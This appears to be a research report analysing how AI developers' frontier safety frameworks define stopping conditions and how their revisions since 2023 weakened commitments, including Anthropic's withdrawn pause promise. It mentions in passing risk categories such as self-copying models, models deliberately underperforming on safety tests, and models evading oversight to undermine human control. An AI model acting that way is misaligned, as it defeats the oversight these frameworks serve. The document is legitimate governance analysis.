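| Who decides? | Unstated for most findings; an officer oversees | Chief executive or delegate; board may reverse | Unstated | Leadership team | Board of four officers oversees |
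| Who may amend? | Board, after consulting the trust | Chief executive; board may reverse | Unstated | Company expects to update; approver unstated | Executive leadership committee |

### Which promises were conditions for stopping?

On a strict reading, an abandonment condition needs a trigger that people can recognise when it occurs, and a stop that follows unless the promised safeguards are ready. Anthropic's pause for self-copying models comes closest, because the text specified the tasks, the pass mark and the consequence, although the tasks were provisional. Anthropic's more famous commitment to "pause the scaling and/or delay the deployment" of models when safety fell behind would not qualify by itself, because "and/or" lets the company choose which to do. The testing rules later in the text made it a promise to stop training.

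As if-then commitments, OpenAI's two limits have a definite consequence but only a partly defined trigger. A model that stayed critical could not be developed further. The company described each grade in some detail, but two careful people using those descriptions could still grade the same model differently. In *On OpenAI's Preparedness Framework*, Mowshowitz was glad the document existed and thought it better than expected, but he found it vague in places, thought the critical thresholds seemed too high, and warned that it relied on people "honoring its spirit and not gaming the metrics".

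G42 commits to a firm consequence, but the condition that triggers it is very loose. Meta's commitment to pause immediately while it investigates a model that looks critical is a real condition for stopping. Its commitment to a lasting stop is weaker because it applies only once the company has decided that it can't reduce the risk and that no other barrier exists. Google DeepMind's clause fails the strict test because stopping was one of several options. The company had also not yet matched its safeguards to its capability levels, so nobody could have said which ones had to be ready.

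### The levels that nobody had defined

Anthropic defined ASL-2 and ASL-3 in 2023 and left the higher levels undefined, an approach it compared to "building the airplane while flying it". It argued that any attempt to define all the later levels would almost certainly "not stand the test of time". Unlike biosafety rules, which can name germs that already exist, the higher ASLs would have to describe systems that nobody had built.

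Anthropic guessed that an ASL-4 model might be the main source of national security risk in an area such as biological weapons, survive on its own in the real world, or give a huge boost to a malicious AI programme. It warned that the final definition would probably look quite different, and it did not try to define any higher level.

One objection is that if nobody has defined ASL-4, no test can show that a model has reached it, so the promise to pause is empty for the models that would be most dangerous.

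Anthropic set a deadline for defining each later level. It promised to write the ASL-4 tests before training any ASL-3 model, and the ASL-5 tests before training any ASL-4 model. If a model triggered the ASL-3 tests before the ASL-4 tests existed, training could not continue. A missing definition was therefore itself a condition for stopping, and outsiders could easily check it by seeing whether the company had published one.

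Any definition of the next, higher threshold would meet Anthropic's deadline, including a lenient one. The company would also be writing that definition with a valuable model half trained, when it would be under pressure to continue. Boulding's executives got little help from stopping rules they had written themselves.

The deadline still seems better than what some other companies did. When a model reached a threshold, G42 would update its framework to define a more advanced threshold, but the passages METR quotes don't require G42 to stop anything in the meantime. Google DeepMind listed higher levels as future work, to consider especially when models were close to the existing levels.

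OpenAI instead described all four grades in every area from the start. Its critical grade for autonomy covered a model that could carry out AI research entirely on its own, a danger that Anthropic thought might belong above ASL-4. OpenAI admitted that its thresholds were speculative and said it would keep refining them. Developers could therefore set limits for the most dangerous models in 2023 if they accepted that those limits would probably change.

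## How have developers changed their thresholds and tests since 2023?

Developers have weakened existing commitments about three times as often as they have strengthened them, although they have also added many new ones. Some edits removed numbers that would have helped an outsider tell when a model had reached a threshold. Others changed how often the developer tests its models, or what it does when a test goes badly. The clearest exception is Google DeepMind's April 2026 revision, which tightened more commitments than it loosened.

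### How to count a change

Zhu collected 43 framework documents from twelve developers, the newest from July 2026. Amazon, Cohere, G42, Magic and NVIDIA had each published only one labelled version, so all the revisions came from the other seven. Zhu traced 710 commitments through twelve of these revisions, leaving out six of Anthropic's smaller ones and Google DeepMind's first.

A commitment here is any statement of what a developer will do, intends to do or may do. For each commitment in the older text, Zhu looked for its counterpart in the newer one. A change was material if it altered what the commitment covered, what triggered it, who carried it out, what the developer disclosed, what followed from a result, or how firmly the commitment bound the developer, as when "may" replaced "will". Rewording a sentence without changing its strength didn't count as material. Zhu counted an edit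 as a weakening if it tightened a commitment in one respect and loosened it in another.

Zhu then read the developer's own account of the revision, such as a changelog or a blog post, and asked whether someone who had read only that would know that the commitment had changed and in which direction. The answer was sometimes "partly", as with Microsoft's 2026 revision. Microsoft used to promise a discussion every six months about how to improve its framework, and now promises one at least every twelve months. Its changelog mentions "Adjusting the update cadence to align with regulatory obligations". A reader would learn from this that the schedule had changed, but not that Microsoft could now hold half as many discussions.

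On Zhu's strict standard, a partly announced change like this one counts as silent. On the lenient standard, a change is silent only if the developer's account doesn't point to it at all. xAI published no account of any of its four revisions, so the figures cover the other eight, which contain 392 material changes. Developers clearly announced 140 of these, partly announced 134, and left out 118. The silent share is 64% on the strict standard and 30% on the lenient one.

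| Revision | Weakened, removed or moved elsewhere | Strengthened | Added | Silent (strict) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic 1.0 to 2.0 | 47 | 10 | 22 | 56% |
| Anthropic 2.2 to 3.0 | 56 | 4 | 26 | 67% |
| OpenAI Beta to 2 | 30 | 2 | 10 | 57% |
| Google DeepMind 2.0 to 3.0 | 17 | 7 | 8 | 75% |
| Google DeepMind 3.0 to 3.1 | 6 | 10 | 11 | 48% |
| Meta 1.1 to 2 | 11 | 13 | 57 | 67% |
| Microsoft 1 to 2026 | 9 | 4 | 8 | 86% |
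| Naver 2024 to 2.0 | 11 | 4 | 9 | 71% |
| xAI, four revisions | 43 | 23 | 22 | No account |

The three-to-one ratio of weakenings to strengthenings leaves out 173 additions, nearly half of them from Meta's 2026 revision and Anthropic's version 3.0. If every addition counted as a strengthening, the share of weakenings would fall from 75% to about 48%. That would be generous to the developers, because a new sentence about what a company "may" do also counts as an addition. The 75% figure is probably more useful for judging conditions for stopping. A condition agreed in advance only helps if it is still in the framework when the developer reaches it, and a new commitment on another subject doesn't replace it.

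Developers were also less open about weakenings than about strengthenings. On the strict standard, 70% of weakenings were silent (130 of 187), compared with 52% of strengthenings (28 of 54). On the lenient standard, the rates were nearly equal, at 33% and 30%. Developers therefore mentioned the subject of a change about as often in both cases, but were less likely to make the direction of the change clear when it was a weakening.

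### How far to trust the count

The direction of the changes is the most reliable result. Zhu gave a sample of 50 items to two other Claude models, which agreed closely with the original codes on whether a commitment had weakened. The share of weakenings stays between 67% and 78% when any one developer is excluded, and falls only to 70% when the mixed edits are excluded.

The silence rates are less reliable. The same two models agreed with Zhu much less well on whether a developer had announced a change, scoring about 0.6 on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance. The usual minimum for even tentative conclusions is 0.667. Most of the disagreement was about whether a change was "announced" or "partly announced". Zhu's lenient rate fell from 53% to 30% after a re-examination of the disputed items, while the strict rate fell only from 67% to 64%. The safest reading is that someone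 relying on the changelogs would not learn the direction of most material changes. It is less certain how many changes the developers left out altogether.

Zhu wrote the coding rules and was the only person to code the documents independently. The Claude models also used for coding came from Anthropic, one of the companies in the study. Their agreement could partly reflect similarities in how they process text, so a second human coder would add more than a fourth Claude run.

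The rates also depend on how finely Zhu divided each document into commitments. If a company relaxes one requirement that Zhu split into three commitments, and the changelog describes the change vaguely, it counts as three silent changes. Grouping the changes by section lowers the strict rate to 49% and the lenient rate to 20%. The count also weights every edit equally, so Microsoft's less frequent meetings count as much as a lost promise to pause. Nobody has done the same analysis of, say, bank or airline safety policies, so it's hard to tell whether 64% is unusually high.

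The edits themselves are therefore worth reading. Zhu quotes both versions of each of these.

| Developer and date | Before | After | Developer's account |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, April 2025 | Continue to enable outside research and government access | Outside evaluation at the company's discretion | Not mentioned |
| Google DeepMind, September 2025 | AI progress accelerates substantially, "e.g. 2x", from 2020–2024 rates | AI progress accelerates substantially from "historical rates" | Definitions "sharpened" |
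| Microsoft, February 2026 | Discuss improvements every six months | Discuss them at least every twelve months | Schedule adjusted to fit regulation |
| Meta, April 2026 | High risk: "Do not release" | High risk: "Deploy with mitigations" | Change stated |
| xAI, June 2026 | Dishonesty rate below 1 in 2 on a named test | Unspecified criteria with "a margin of security" | None published |
| Naver, July 2026 | Aim to test quarterly, and sooner if performance rises sixfold | Assess before launch and evaluate afterwards | One performance criterion replaced by context, use and impact |

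### Thresholds that lost their numbers

Version 2.0 of Google DeepMind's framework (2025) set a threshold for a model that "can or has been used" to speed up AI development, with progress substantially faster than its 2020–2024 rate, for example double. The first version had used a tripling. In version 3.0, seven months after version 2.0, Google kept the word "substantially" but gave no number and replaced the dates with "historical rates".

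Removing the dates matters as well as removing the 2x. Suppose AI progress averaged 10 units a year from 2020 to 2024, rose to 15 in 2025 and reached 20 in 2026. Under the old wording, 20 is double the baseline and matches the example exactly. Under the new wording, a company could compare 20 with the previous year's 15 and call it a one-third increase, which may or may not be substantial. Neither version includes a way to measure AI progress, so the old threshold was less exact than it looked, but it did give outsiders a figure to argue about.

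A smaller edit to the same sentence may have changed more. Version 2.0 covered a model that *could* speed up research, while version 3.0 covers only one that *has been used* to do so. A condition for stopping is less useful if it takes effect after the thing it was meant to catch. Google says it looks at its own experience because it doesn't expect other groups to put significantly more effort into AI research than it does, so its own rate of progress is good evidence of what its models can do. That is a fair point, and the delay may be short if Google puts every capable model to work immediately, but the condition still can't be met until the faster progress shows up in Google's results.

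Google made other thresholds less specific in the same revision. Version 2.0 set a threshold for models that cut the cost of serious cyberattacks by "an order of magnitude or more". Version 3.0 refers instead to "sufficient uplift", or help, that adds to expected harm at a severe scale. For biological and similar weapons, Google replaced a description of the help a model might give with a reference to unspecified scenarios. It also extended that threshold from poorly resourced attackers to moderately resourced ones, so the new version could be broader in practice. Google staff may have precise scenarios that they keep private for good reason, since a detailed one could help an attacker, but outsiders can't tell how strict the threshold is without them.

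Google DeepMind presented these changes as an improvement. In *Strengthening our Frontier Safety Framework*, Flynn, King and Dragan (2025) wrote that the company had "sharpened" its definitions to identify the threats that deserve the most rigorous treatment. They also announced a new threshold for models that could manipulate people on a large scale, and extended safety reviews to large internal uses of models that accelerate AI research. The framework does include both additions. Axios' *Google AI risk document spotlights risk of models resisting shutdown* (2025) led with the new risks that the framework covered. By Zhu's strict standard, the announcement clearly identified none of the 17 weakenings.

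Removing a numeric threshold does not necessarily remove a protection, as xAI's change illustrates. xAI's old rule for deployment was a dishonesty rate below 1 in 2 on MASK, a test of whether models lie, so a model that lied 49% of the time would have passed. The current framework applies criteria to each risk that xAI identifies and includes a safety margin, which could in principle be much stricter. The main loss is that only xAI can now know whether a model meets the rule, which anyone with access to MASK could have checked before. xAI has given no reason for the change.

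OpenAI moved in the opposite direction on AI research. Its *Preparedness Framework* (2025) kept a version of the old critical level, fully automated AI research, and added a measurable alternative. A model also reaches the critical level if it produces a generation's worth of improvement in one-fifth of the time that equivalent progress took in 2024, and sustains that pace for several months. OpenAI gives the example of making progress comparable to the step from o1 to o3 in four weeks.

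This measure is easier to check than "substantially accelerating from historical rates", although deciding what counts as a generation still takes judgement. It has the same timing problem as Google's edit. OpenAI calls the speed measure a lagging indicator, and several months at five times the old pace would produce a lot of progress before the evidence was complete. OpenAI intends the other half of the definition, a superhuman research agent, to give earlier warning.

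OpenAI also set a fixed baseline for biological and chemical weapons. It now asks how much a model helps a novice compared with the tools available in 2021, so rivals' later releases don't affect the comparison.

### From fixed intervals to release dates

In its first framework, Google DeepMind aimed to test models at fixed intervals, but version 3.0 sets no such intervals. Google assesses a new model for its first external release, and assesses later versions if they have meaningful new abilities or perform materially better. It also says it carries out parts of the assessment at various points during development.

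Naver had aimed to run tests every quarter, with an extra test if performance rose sixfold, but now plans assessments around a product's launch. Anthropic also dropped a fourfold increase in effective compute as a trigger for testing. Including these two, three of the seven developers that revised their frameworks have given up a numerical rule for when to test.

A testing schedule tied to computing power can miss a sudden improvement that uses little of it. In theory, effective compute accounts for better methods, but a developer has to know how much a method helps before it can make the adjustment. In its 2025 framework, OpenAI observed that improvements in reasoning could produce new abilities with less training than before, and that it was releasing models more often. It therefore planned automated tests that staff could run frequently, with slower expert studies to check that the automated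 tests still worked.

Testing around releases works well for detecting the risk that customers will misuse a model. It works less well for the risks of theft and of the company's own use of the model for AI research, because both can happen months before launch. Google partly addresses this by requiring a review before large-scale internal use of a model that has reached one of its AI research thresholds. But the review depends on someone noticing that the model has reached the threshold, and the old testing interval guaranteed that staff would check.

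### What happens at the threshold

Meta's move from "Do not release" to "Deploy with mitigations" for high-risk models is a smaller change than it sounds, because both versions let Meta release a model once it is confident that the remaining risk is moderate. Under the old version, Meta had to withhold a high-risk model and work on reducing its risk to moderate. The new one allows release only if Meta has strong evidence that its protections bring the risk down to moderate or lower, even when people attack them.

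Zhu recorded the edit as partly strengthening and partly weakening the framework, which the coding rules count as a weakening. That seems about right, because although the demand for evidence is firmer, staff now start from a procedure for achieving release rather than a rule against it. Meta listed the change plainly in its changelog, but the entry gives no reason.

Meta was less open about an earlier edit. In March 2025 it replaced the file for version 1.1 with a different text but kept the version number. The original covered models that matched or exceeded the best existing ones, while the replacement covered only those that exceeded them. Meta also changed the finding that would stop a release from one about a catastrophic outcome to one about a threat scenario. Zhu found nine files that developers had replaced in this way, most with trivial corrections.

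Google DeepMind loosened its commitment to stop over several versions. At first it promised to pause or to adopt some other precaution. In version 2.0, it wrote that if available protections were not enough, its response "may involve putting deployment or further development on hold" until they were. This was a weak promise because "may" left the company free to do something else. The sentence is missing from the section on response plans in version 3.0 and from the corresponding section in 3.1.

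Under Google's framework, reviewers must still approve the case that a model is safe before its public release. The framework originally contained an incomplete promise to pause. Version 3.0 instead lists circumstances in which a model's risk is acceptable for further development. A reader could infer that development should stop if none of them applies, but the list begins with "for example", so other circumstances might also qualify.

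By contrast, OpenAI kept an explicit stop. Under its 2025 framework, for each of its three main risks, OpenAI must "halt further development" of a critical model until it has specified safeguards that would meet its critical standard. OpenAI had not written that standard when it published the framework, so the halt would apply to the first critical model unless OpenAI wrote the standard in time. This makes the commitment quite strong as written, but OpenAI could lift the halt by specifying safeguards, which takes less work than building them. Elsewhere in the framework, however, OpenAI does require safeguards that sufficiently reduce the risk during development.

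### OpenAI's categories and outside checks

OpenAI's 2025 revision also changed which risks these rules cover. The new framework tracks biological and chemical weapons, cybersecurity, and AI's ability to improve itself. A risk qualifies if it is plausible, measurable, severe, new compared with what people could do without advanced AI, and either immediate or impossible to remedy.

OpenAI moved other parts of the old categories to a second list for further research. This list includes nuclear and radiological weapons, models that copy themselves and acquire resources, and models that deliberately do badly on safety tests. Persuasion, one of the four areas graded in 2023, is on neither list. For the research categories, OpenAI promises to study the danger, develop tests and share summaries where feasible, but it sets no level of ability at which it would stop.

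OpenAI had a sensible reason for splitting autonomy into separate risks. A model that speeds up AI research poses a different problem from one that survives on its own in the outside world, and the two need different tests. OpenAI also considered its account of autonomous survival immature. But self-copying had been one of the most precisely defined triggers in Anthropic's first framework, so OpenAI could have kept a provisional limit and revised it later.

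*OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, an essay on the revision, praised OpenAI's clearer thinking about how tests and protections fit together, and its attention to misaligned models that it uses internally. But the essay concluded that the framework "isn't much of a commitment", because the passages on safeguards say little about how sure OpenAI must be that they work. OpenAI had promised stronger requirements on this point in its announcement, *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025).

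OpenAI also softened its commitment to outside scrutiny. In 2023 it undertook to keep giving researchers and governments access to its models for testing, but the 2025 text leaves outside evaluation to the company's discretion. This change is not among the twelve items in the changelog. The changelog also omits a new rule that smaller or adapted versions of a model that was below the high threshold will ordinarily need no additional safety measures. The rule is reasonable for a version that is merely smaller, but extra training on biology could make an adapted model more dangerous than the original.

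xAI's August 2025 revision made a similar change. In February it had committed to having outside experts attack its safeguards, and to notifying law enforcement immediately in certain cases. By August it "may" give outsiders fuller versions of its publications, and "may" notify the authorities.

### Changes without reasons

*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) reached a similar conclusion using a different method. It scored the twelve frameworks against 65 criteria, most adapted from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Scores ranged from 8% for Cohere to 34% for Anthropic, with a median of 18%. A company that copied the best practice on each criterion from its competitors would have scored 54%.

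These are low marks, but the standard comes from industries with decades of accident records. The marks are also based on what companies had written down, which may differ from what they do. A company with a vaguer document could still follow a stricter process.

xAI and Google DeepMind both revised their frameworks while the study was under way, so the team could score the old and new texts. Both lost marks. xAI lost them on outside testing and on how it escalates problems. Google DeepMind lost them on the definition of its thresholds and on monitoring after release, partly because it replaced a promise that staff *will* update a model's safety case with one that they *may* do so if they think it necessary. It also removed the names of the three internal councils that could approve a response to a dangerous model, and referred instead to an "appropriate governance function". Nobody outside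 the company can now tell from the text who would make that decision.

Stelling and colleagues object that without a reason for each change, an outsider can't tell whether a company is correcting a commitment or backing away from it. They don't assume that the companies acted in bad faith. Experience may have shown that some of the original commitments were badly drafted. Stelling and colleagues contrast these revisions with Anthropic's version 3.0, which the company defended at length.

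Anthropic, however, explained why it revised its policy better than it listed what had changed. By Zhu's strict standard, its account of version 3.0 did not mention 67% of the material changes, despite running to more than 14,000 words. Google's 358-word account of version 3.1 left out 48%, the lowest share of the eight revisions. Across the eight, accounts with more separate items tended to omit a smaller share of the changes, while length made little difference. The sample is small, but the pattern is plausible because an essay about why a policy needed to change can easily leave out the deletion of a footnote.

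### A revision that mostly tightened

Version 3.1 of Google's safety framework, published on 17 April 2026, added thresholds for "significant" harm below the existing ones for "severe" harm. One covers help with biological, chemical, radiological or nuclear weapons. Another covers models that are aware enough of their situation, and able enough to evade basic oversight, that Google could not rule out their undermining human control. If a model reaches either threshold, Google assesses the remaining risk and applies protections in proportion to it.

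Google also raised the recommended security for models that reach its misuse thresholds. It added measures against insiders and well-funded criminal groups, such as background checks for staff with sensitive access and round-the-clock incident response. It now promises to review the framework at least once a year. It also deleted the words "for example" from its criteria for accepting risk, which turned illustrations into conditions. These conditions aren't rigid, because Google can still "otherwise assess" that its security is adequate.

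*Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, a review by a GovAI team member, called the update a meaningful improvement. The reviewer especially liked the lower thresholds, because they start the process before a danger becomes severe. But the framework doesn't explain how significant harm differs from severe harm, or which tests would show that a model could undermine human control. A new section on governance mentions responsibilities and escalation procedures without naming who can block a release.

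Version 3.1 contains at least one change in the other direction. If a model sets off an early warning, Google may now respond by "updating the alert threshold to ensure the safety buffer remains appropriate", provided it judges that the risk is acceptable and the model is still far from the danger level. This lets the company move a threshold after a model has reached it, when it has the most to gain from doing so, although developers do need to replace outdated tests and alerts that every new model sets off. The changelog mentions only "more detail on our risk management process".

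Zhu counted ten strengthenings and six weakenings in this revision. The changelog clearly described eight of the strengthenings and none of the weakenings. So readers need more than a changelog even for the revision that tightened a framework most. Version 3.1 also kept the September wording of the research threshold, without the 2x.

### What the law requires when a framework changes

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) took effect on 1 January 2026. A large developer that makes a material modification to its framework must publish the new version and a justification within 30 days. The law doesn't define "material modification". It allows fines of up to $1 million for each violation of a developer's own framework, but Stelling and colleagues point out that it is unclear what would count as a violation.

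Developers that sign the European Union's code of practice must assess their frameworks at least every twelve months and send each update to the EU's AI Office within five business days. Each update must come with a changelog stating how and why the framework has changed.

Neither set of rules requires a developer to list every material change. Microsoft's line about adjusting its schedule roughly describes what changed and why, so it might well satisfy both. The change also shows that a legal minimum can lead a developer to weaken a commitment. Microsoft had promised a review every six months, the European code's minimum is one a year, and Microsoft gave alignment with regulation as its reason for the change.

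Fines could have a similar effect, since a company that can be fined for breaking its own promises has a reason to make fewer or vaguer ones. The figures don't show this so far. Weakenings made up 78% of the traced changes before SB 53 took effect and 72% afterwards, while the strict silence rate rose from 60% to 67%. There were too few revisions in either period to tell what effect the law had, but there is no sign that its duty to justify changes made developers more forthcoming about them.

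Some companies now keep a separate document for legal compliance. OpenAI (2026) published a Frontier Governance Framework in May to explain how its practices fit the Californian and European rules, while its Preparedness Framework remains "the foundation" of its approach. Anthropic also has a compliance framework. Companies can move commitments from their main framework into a second document. Zhu found eight commitments that had moved to a companion document or to a section of non-binding recommendations, six of them without a clear announcement.

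Zhu proposes requiring developers to list each material change and its direction, in a form readers can check against the text. Microsoft's entry might then have read: "Reduced the minimum frequency of framework reviews from every six months to every twelve." Google's might have read: "Removed the 2x example from the AI research threshold and replaced the 2020–2024 baseline." Each entry would take a minute to write, and the company could add its reasons underneath.

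A redline, a copy of the new text with every edit marked, would also satisfy the proposal. Anthropic has published redlines for five of its revisions, though not for version 3.0. When Zhu checked one of them, it showed all five material changes, while the written summaries that came with it left two unclear. But a redline doesn't separate important edits from punctuation fixes, or show whether a commitment has become stronger or weaker. A revision with 86 material changes would still take a reader hours to work through.

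Companies might also dispute which changes are material, or describe a weakening as a clarification. A list of changes would at least put that description next to the changed sentence, where a critic could challenge it. The EU's AI Office already receives each signatory's updates, so it could compare the old and new texts itself without waiting for a new rule.

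## What became of Anthropic's promise to pause?

Anthropic promised in 2023 to pause training if its safeguards fell behind its models, narrowed the promise in 2024, and withdrew it in February 2026. Some of the edits fixed rules that had worked badly, but the last one removed the commitment to pause. Anthropic made that change openly, and before it thought any of its models had reached the levels where a pause was most likely.

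Little in version 1.0 suggested that the promise would end that way. Anthropic called its main requirements "difficult, binding constraints" that might start to matter within a year or two. It even planned for its business partners to keep using older models during a pause. It expected most amendments to be small, such as adding a safety level or adjusting a test.

### Four lapses and a new policy

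On 15 October 2024, the day version 2.0 took effect, Anthropic published a list of four ways it had fallen short of version 1.0.

- It finished its latest round of tests three days after the three-month deadline.

- It replaced the sample self-copying tasks with others without amending the policy, which on one reading of the text it had to do.

- In some tests it left out basic ways of drawing out a model's abilities, such as letting the model reason step by step or keeping the best of several attempts.

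- In one area of risk, it had not designed its tests to provide the sixfold safety buffer.

The weak tests are more serious than the three-day delay, which hardly matters. An inadequately tested model looks less capable than it is, and the promise to pause depended on tests detecting what a model could do. Anthropic judged that all four lapses had posed minimal risk. It deserves credit for publishing them, since outsiders could hardly have discovered most of them.

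Anthropic concluded that it needed more flexible rules and should track its compliance better. Version 2.0 then relaxed three of the four rules the company had broken: it extended the testing interval from three months to six, let staff change the tests without the board's approval, and dropped the sixfold buffer. Anthropic said that the three-month schedule had pushed teams to test often rather than thoroughly, and that nobody could yet predict how large a buffer a model needed. Both explanations are believable, and the weak tests on the list support the first.

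The longer interval still loosened the limit, by an amount that can be roughly estimated from Anthropic's own figures. The interval covers improvements to a finished model, because a separate rule still required full tests after a fourfold rise in effective compute. Anthropic informally estimated that such improvements were equivalent to a threefold rise in effective compute per year, which is a factor of 1.32 in three months and 1.73 in six. In the worst case, a model is also just short of a fourfold rise from training when the deadline arrives. It could then be about 5.3 times beyond its last test under the old interval (4 × 1.32) and 6.9 times under the new one (4 × 1.73). Only the smaller figure is within a sixfold buffer. Rushed tests were a real problem for Anthropic, but a one-week grace period would have been enough to cover a three-day delay.

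Another change made the trigger more sensitive. Under version 1.0, a model set it off by passing a warning test. Under version 2.0, Anthropic had to make a positive case that the model was well short of the threshold, or else treat the model as having crossed it. This put the burden of proof in the right place, but it left outsiders with less to check. They could compare a score with a pass mark under the old rule, but under the new one the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer decided whether an argument was convincing.

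The company also dropped its unusually exact trigger for self-copying. If a model reached that level, Anthropic would now run more tests and prepare faster, but would not automatically move to stronger safeguards. Anthropic said it no longer believed such a model would need ASL-3 protection. Reasons based on the danger are the right kind for relaxing a limit, but Anthropic gave no evidence for this one in the changelog.

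### A narrower pause

Anthropic still introduced version 2.0 as a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without adequate safeguards. The main change was in what the company would do if a model turned out to need ASL-3 safeguards that were not ready.

The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer could now approve interim measures. These had to provide "the same level of assurance" as the proper safeguards, but could be quicker or simpler to put in place. Examples included blocking some of the model's answers and keeping its weights on an isolated network. If no interim measure was good enough, Anthropic would withdraw the model from use or, if the danger was theft, delete the weights. It thought this would rarely be necessary.

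Interim measures fixed a gap by giving the company something it could do immediately on finding that a model its customers were using was more dangerous than it had thought. But a commenter in the LessWrong discussion *Anthropic's updated Responsible Scaling Policy* pointed out that the rule seemed to let the company offer such a model more or less indefinitely without ever building the safeguards it had specified. This would do no harm if the interim measures were as good as those safeguards, but the two executives who approved the measures would also judge whether they were.

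Interim measures did not allow Anthropic to train a stronger model, however. In a separate clause, which lasted through version 2.2, Anthropic promised not to train any model at least as capable as one that needed ASL-3 security until that security was in place. Suppose a finished model at 400 units of effective compute needs the security and Anthropic doesn't have it. Anthropic would have to stop training its next model when it reached 400 units. Anthropic left out the "and/or" of version 1.0 and accepted no substitute for ASL-3 security, so the new promise was arguably firmer than the old one on this point.

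It was also narrower, because the clause named only ASL-3 security, and Anthropic activated its ASL-3 safeguards in May 2025. For more dangerous models, the promise to stop depended on the general commitment in the introduction and a rule that Anthropic would describe the required safeguards before training any model that reached a threshold.

In March 2025, version 2.1 removed the deadline for writing the ASL-4 tests, about two months before it was due. The deadline was a condition for stopping that outsiders could easily check. Anthropic argued that dangerous abilities don't arrive in neat levels, so it made more sense to review all the thresholds whenever it strengthened its safeguards. The same version also added a higher threshold for weapons, so Anthropic had done some of the work that the deadline required.

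### The promise disappears

On 24 February 2026, Anthropic completely rewrote the policy as version 3.0, which contains two lists. The first sets out what the company plans to do regardless of its rivals. The second sets out what the whole industry would have to do to keep catastrophic risk low, and Anthropic says it "cannot commit to following" this list unilaterally. Neither list includes a general promise that Anthropic will stop on its own when safeguards fall short.

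| Version | What Anthropic promised to stop | What would end the stop |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0 (September 2023) | Training of a model that set off the warning tests, if ASL-3 security was not ready | The security, or new tests if the old ones proved too cautious |
| 2.0 to 2.2 (October 2024 to February 2026) | Training of any model at least as capable as one that needed ASL-3 security | The security, once Anthropic judged it sufficient for the model |
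| 3.0 onwards (February 2026) | Development and release, but only if Anthropic has a clear lead or its close rivals all have strong safeguards | A strong case that the risk is contained, safeguards to match those rivals, or the loss of the lead |

In version 3.1, five weeks later, Anthropic added that it remained free to pause whenever it thought fit. It called this a clarification, which is accurate because a company can pause without a policy allowing it. Within three years, Anthropic had gone from promising to pause to stating that it could. It kept the same structure in version 3.4, from July 2026.

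### Anthropic's reasons

Anthropic argued in part that a company that stops alone lets less careful rivals set the pace. It also gave reasons that have less to do with rivals, the most specific of which concerns its tests.

The tests had turned out to be much less decisive than Anthropic expected. In biology, its models now passed most of the quick ones, so the company could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but passing them didn't show that the risk was high either. Anthropic supported a long laboratory trial, and the results were still ambiguous. Such trials also take so long that stronger models are available before they finish. The company had hoped that reaching a threshold would give it clear evidence to show governments and other developers. Instead, it had strengthened its own safeguards as a precaution and had a weak case for asking anyone else to do the same.

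This was new information, and it does undermine the hope of persuading others. It is a weaker reason for dropping the pause, because version 2.0 already required Anthropic to treat a model with ambiguous results as though it had crossed the threshold. Anthropic did so in May 2025 and found the burden reasonable. The rule is harder to follow when crossing the threshold means a long pause. A company might sensibly add a filter because it can't rule out a danger, but be unwilling to stop for years on the same evidence.

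Anthropic also pointed to governments, which had acted slowly on AI safety and become more interested in competitiveness and growth. The company had always expected to need their help with the highest safeguards. Karnofsky, who led the rewrite, puts less weight on this reason in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*. He regards the political disappointment as nothing new and says the revision was mainly meant to correct design flaws.

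The last of these reasons is that one company may be unable to build the higher safeguards. Anthropic cited a report on protecting model weights by the research organisation RAND. RAND judged its top security standard, meant to stop the most capable state hackers, to be "currently not possible". According to Karnofsky, Anthropic's leaders saw a reasonable chance that within two years its models would cross thresholds requiring protection against state-backed attackers. He saw no plausible way for the company to be ready by then without pausing, possibly for years, or doing something else that would slow it just as much.

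Anthropic had made the promise for exactly the case in which safeguards were not ready in time. In version 1.0 of its Responsible Scaling Policy, it warned that the higher safety levels might require research breakthroughs, and it undertook to keep its finances ready for a pause. Learning that the safeguards will be late makes a pause more likely but doesn't make the model any safer, so it is not a good reason to drop the promise.

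Some people had anticipated the difficulty. Oliver Habryka, who runs LessWrong, writes in the comments that he had repeatedly told Anthropic employees the company could not keep out state-backed hackers, and that he expected it to change the requirement before it had to meet it. He says most of them dismissed this, and some told him to defer to people with better credentials. Karnofsky recalls having a similar doubt when he first promoted these policies. He thought it was still worth agreeing on the goal, and that people would "figure something out" if powerful models arrived early and regulation did not.

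Anthropic could have kept the pause commitment and defined ASL-4 and ASL-5 so that compliance was easy. It says it rejected this option because such definitions would have undermined the spirit of the policy. Keeping the pause on those terms would have drawn less criticism, but it would not have stopped any development.

### Pressure on the people who judge

The best argument for version 3.0 is Karnofsky's account of working under version 2. He joined Anthropic full-time in January 2025 to work mainly on the policy. He felt "an enormous amount of pressure" to find that the models lacked the relevant abilities, or that the safeguards were on track, because any other finding could have forced a damaging pause or slowdown. He doesn't think Anthropic made any unreasonable decisions, but he wanted the pressure gone. GovAI identified the same incentive in its assessment of version 3.0.

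This testimony is useful, partly because it doesn't flatter the company. Research on stopping also suggests we should expect this when people with a stake in continuing have to interpret the limit. But the testimony supports more than one remedy. Boulding's executives did better when somebody else set the rule or made the decision, so Anthropic could have kept the pause and had an outsider decide when a model had crossed a threshold. Instead, it kept making that decision itself and dropped the pause. Its staff now have less reason to slant their findings, because less depends on what they find.

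Karnofsky would probably answer that no suitable outsider exists yet. He describes external review as experimental and high-stakes, because a company has little recourse if a reviewer with access to its secrets publishes an unreasonable verdict. Many potential reviewers also have friends at Anthropic or might receive donations from its employees. These are good reasons to hand over the decision slowly, but they don't show that the company should make it with nothing at stake.

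### What replaced the pause

In place of the pause, Anthropic now relies on public goals, regular reports and, in some cases, outside reviewers.

Anthropic's goals are in a Frontier Safety Roadmap, which covers security, alignment, safeguards and policy. One goal is to become better at finding weaknesses in its own models than the hundreds of outsiders in its bug bounty programme combined. Another is to keep central records of all its critical development work and use AI to search them for signs of trouble from employees or models. Anthropic calls these public goals rather than "hard commitments", and promises to grade its progress openly. It may change the goals, but says it will "strive to avoid" lowering them just because it could not meet them.

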